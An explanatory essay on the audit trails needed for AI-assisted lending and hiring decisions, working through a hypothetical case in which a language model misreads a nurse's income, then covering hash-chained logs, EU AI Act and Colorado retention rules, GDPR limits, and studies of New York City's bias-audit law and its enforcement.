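Suppose a nurse applies to the lender in March 2027 and is turned down. She complains, and in June an outside auditor opens her file. The language model that reads bank statements had put her monthly income at $2,900 with 90% confidence. The confidence was below the 93.5% threshold for automation, so the software sent the statement to a reviewer, who confirmed the figure after 40 seconds. Version B of the repayment model then gave her a 77% chance of repaying. The lender requires 80%, so it refused her.

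The statement shows wages from two employers, $2,900 from a hospital and $900 from a clinic. When the auditor reruns version B with the combined income of $3,800, the result is 84%, so the misread income caused the refusal.

The release file shows that version B failed the lender's gate because its recall had fallen too far, and that the chief risk officer allowed it as an exception. Version A gives the nurse 82% even with the wrong income, so she would have got her loan without the exception.

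Each record in the table answers a question that the others can't.

| Record | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, data and threshold | Would the same system have approved her with the right income? |
| Every evaluation run, including failures | How many attempts did version B need? |
| Gate result and any exception | Who allowed version B into use, and why? |
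| Case score, confidence and routing | Did the software follow the lender's rule for human review? |
| What the reviewer saw, decided and gave as reasons | Did the reviewer check the statement or just accept the figure? |
| Appeal and later outcome | Did the lender correct its mistake, and did she repay? |

Developers have little reason to keep records of failed runs, so these records are easily lost. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, but the record of a successful run looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the fifth. If the software numbers every run automatically and the file contains only run 5, the auditor knows to ask for the other four.

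Besides the reviewer's name and decision, the record needs a written reason specific enough to reveal the mistake, such as "hospital wages only" rather than "income confirmed". A forty-second review suggests a hurried check but does not prove one. The lender should also save what was on the reviewer's screen, because the auditor can't blame the reviewer for missing a page the software never displayed. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. They need to show who the reviewer was, what that person could decide, what triggered an intervention and what happened next.

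### Linking records and protecting them

The records are useful only if the auditor can get from one to the next. The nurse's application number should lead to the exact versions that handled her case, and each version number to its release decision, evaluation runs and test data. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends a similar system, with a log of each output, identifiers for datasets and a run number that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model.

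Once the lender knows that its statement reader can miss a second employer, it can also follow the links in the other direction, to every statement that the same version handled. If that version was in use for three months, it would have handled about 25,000 statements, and the lender could recheck the refused applicants first.

The auditor also has to know that nobody changed the records after the complaint. One common protection is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a record. Changing a single digit in the record produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the one before:

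*h*_i = H(*r*_i, *h*_(i−1))

Here *r*_i is record number *i*, *h*_i is its code and H is the function that calculates the code. If an employee changed the nurse's score from 77% to 67%, her record would no longer match its code. Correcting that code would change every later code.

An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate the entire chain. The lender can make this detectable by sending the latest code to an outside body every evening. A tree-shaped version of the method lets an auditor confirm that one record belongs to a set of 100,000 using 17 other codes, without seeing anyone else's file.

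A hash cannot show that a record was true when someone wrote it, or that the lender recorded every case. To check for missing cases, the auditor should compare the number of logged decisions with an independent count, such as the number of decision letters sent.

### When the model is no longer available

The lender runs version B on its own computers, so it can store the model, the surrounding code and the settings, and get the same 77% years later. It can't store a statement reader that it rents, so if the provider changes or retires that model, the auditor can't rerun it and has to rely on what the lender saved at the time.

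Even if the model is still available, its output may vary between runs. Suppose it reads the nurse's income as $2,900 on 30% of runs and as $3,800, the correct figure, on the rest. A single replay would probably give $3,800, which might make the log look false. Ten replays would have a 97% chance of producing $2,900 at least once. The lender should therefore save the full response, along with the prompt, the settings and the provider's dated model name. Results from its monthly test on a fixed set of statements would also help show how the model behaved in March.

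Missing information about a rented model is a legal problem as well. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a checklist for recruitment systems built on other companies' models. Under the AI Act, the company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, but the model's provider holds much of the technical information the company needs. The checklist helps the company identify what is missing but doesn't oblige the provider to supply it.

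A lender that must be able to replay every decision could use a model with public weights and keep its own copy. That model may be less accurate, and would be a poor choice if it misread many more statements. For most lenders, complete logs and a contract that guarantees notice before a model is retired are probably enough.

### How long the law requires records

The AI Act requires logs but does not specify most of their contents. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified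 the match. Article 12 has no such list for credit or hiring, so it does not expressly require a lender to record its reviewers' reasons.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both also require the retention period to suit the system's purpose. Six months would be too short for the lender because a default can take 12 months to appear, so the predictions would be deleted before anyone could compare them with the outcomes.

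Under Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, financial institutions that are providers must keep the logs with their financial services records. Financial institutions that only use a system meet the logging duty by following the governance rules of financial services law, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028 as the start of the logging duty for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, eight months later than for credit and hiring.

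Colorado sets a longer period, requiring organisations that use a covered model to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after each decision. Those records "may include" version identifiers and changelogs. Developers who supply such models to others must keep both, but only for three years after creating the record.

Because of this difference, a lender can have records of its decisions but no changelog for the version it used. Suppose a vendor writes a changelog in January 2027 and the lender uses that version until December 2028. The vendor could delete the changelog in January 2030, although the lender must keep records of its last decisions until December 2031. The lender should therefore store its own copy and keep it for three years after the last decision made with that version.

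In Colorado, a refused applicant can also request the model's name, version number and developer, and the sources of the personal data. An August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required organisations to name each source, including any data broker in between. Under the draft, an organisation would also have broken the law if it could not explain how the model had influenced a refusal.

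### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Detailed records can conflict with privacy law. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask an organisation to delete their data, but it may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise.

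The lender can reduce the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. Release decisions, prompts and thresholds contain almost no personal data, so it can keep them for many years. Bank statements reveal much more, including medical bills and donations, so the lender could delete them once the periods for appeals and legal claims have ended. It would then keep only the score, the version and the outcome, without a name. An auditor could still study patterns but could no longer discover individual errors, such as the reader missing the nurse's second job.

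The test set is harder to preserve because it contains 1,000 real people's loans. If one of them has their data deleted, nobody can repeat the original test exactly. The lender should therefore save each version's result on every loan, without names or financial details, so an auditor can still recalculate the totals.

Deleting personal data need not break the hash chain either. The lender can store the data outside the chain and put in the chain only a code calculated from the data and a long random number. If the lender later deletes the data and the random number, the chain still passes its check, and nobody can work out the data from the code.

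### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. A common rule of thumb is to investigate ratios below 0.8, but the law does not require any particular result.

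In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The study could not establish whether the other employers, about 95%, that had posted no audit were breaking the law.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers make this judgement themselves, and two of them could use the same software while only one needs an audit. A missing audit could mean that an employer had no such tool, considered its tool exempt, was still looking for an auditor or was hiding a bad result. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

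This discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the impact ratios in the study were above 0.8, but an employer with low ratios has a strong reason not to publish them, since the audit could help someone sue for discrimination. Suppose 1,000 employers use such tools and 300 of them have low ratios. If 2% of those 300 publish their audits and 10% of the other employers do, the public sees 76 audits, of which 6 show low ratios. Low ratios would then appear in about 8% of published audits, although 30% of the employers have them.

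*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit reports many ratios.

Missing demographic data made even good ratios uncertain. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that, under this kind of worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic, and when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

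Some audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may cover few or none of the employer's own applicants. It also permits test data when there are too few real records, and in some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random.

The audit trail was also poor. Employers or auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants. They had to drop one report because it disappeared from its website before they had saved it properly. Their recommendations include a public archive run by the enforcement agency, permanent copies of old audits and a version number for every tool. These measures would cost little, but they would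 not reveal employers that wrongly considered themselves exempt.

### What happened when the state checked the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, in which the comptroller's staff later found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

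The 17 findings were only potential violations, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and it concerns employers that had published something. Complaints are even less likely to expose employers that published nothing, because rejected candidates rarely know that an employer used a tool or how much weight it gave the score.

The city accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. The last promise is the most useful, because inspectors can't judge whether the law applies without seeing how an employer's staff use a score. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. These changes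 make better enforcement more likely, but someone would have to repeat the comptroller's test to show whether enforcement has improved.

### Internal and independent audits

Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed an influential plan for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). A company's own auditors would follow a system from its first plans to its release, collect documents at each stage and test it before it could hurt anyone. Internal auditors can see code, training data and failed runs that outsiders rarely see. However, they work for the company, which can overrule them or keep their findings secret.

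Hiring an outside auditor solves only part of this problem. Local Law 144 forbids auditors to have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's system or training data. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit from that auditor in which a tool had failed.

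Gerchick and colleagues were independent of the employers but had only the published summaries. They could show that the audits were weak, but not whether a particular tool discriminated. The journalists who investigated Amsterdam's welfare model had much better access, because city officials ran the journalists' tests on the real records.

The lender could offer similar access and also let the auditor choose which cases to inspect. If 5% of refusals have incomplete records, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sixty files chosen by the lender would prove very little. Before the work starts, the lender should agree that the auditor is free to publish a bad result. The auditor may also need information from the provider of the rented statement reader's model, so the lender has to secure that access when it signs the contract.
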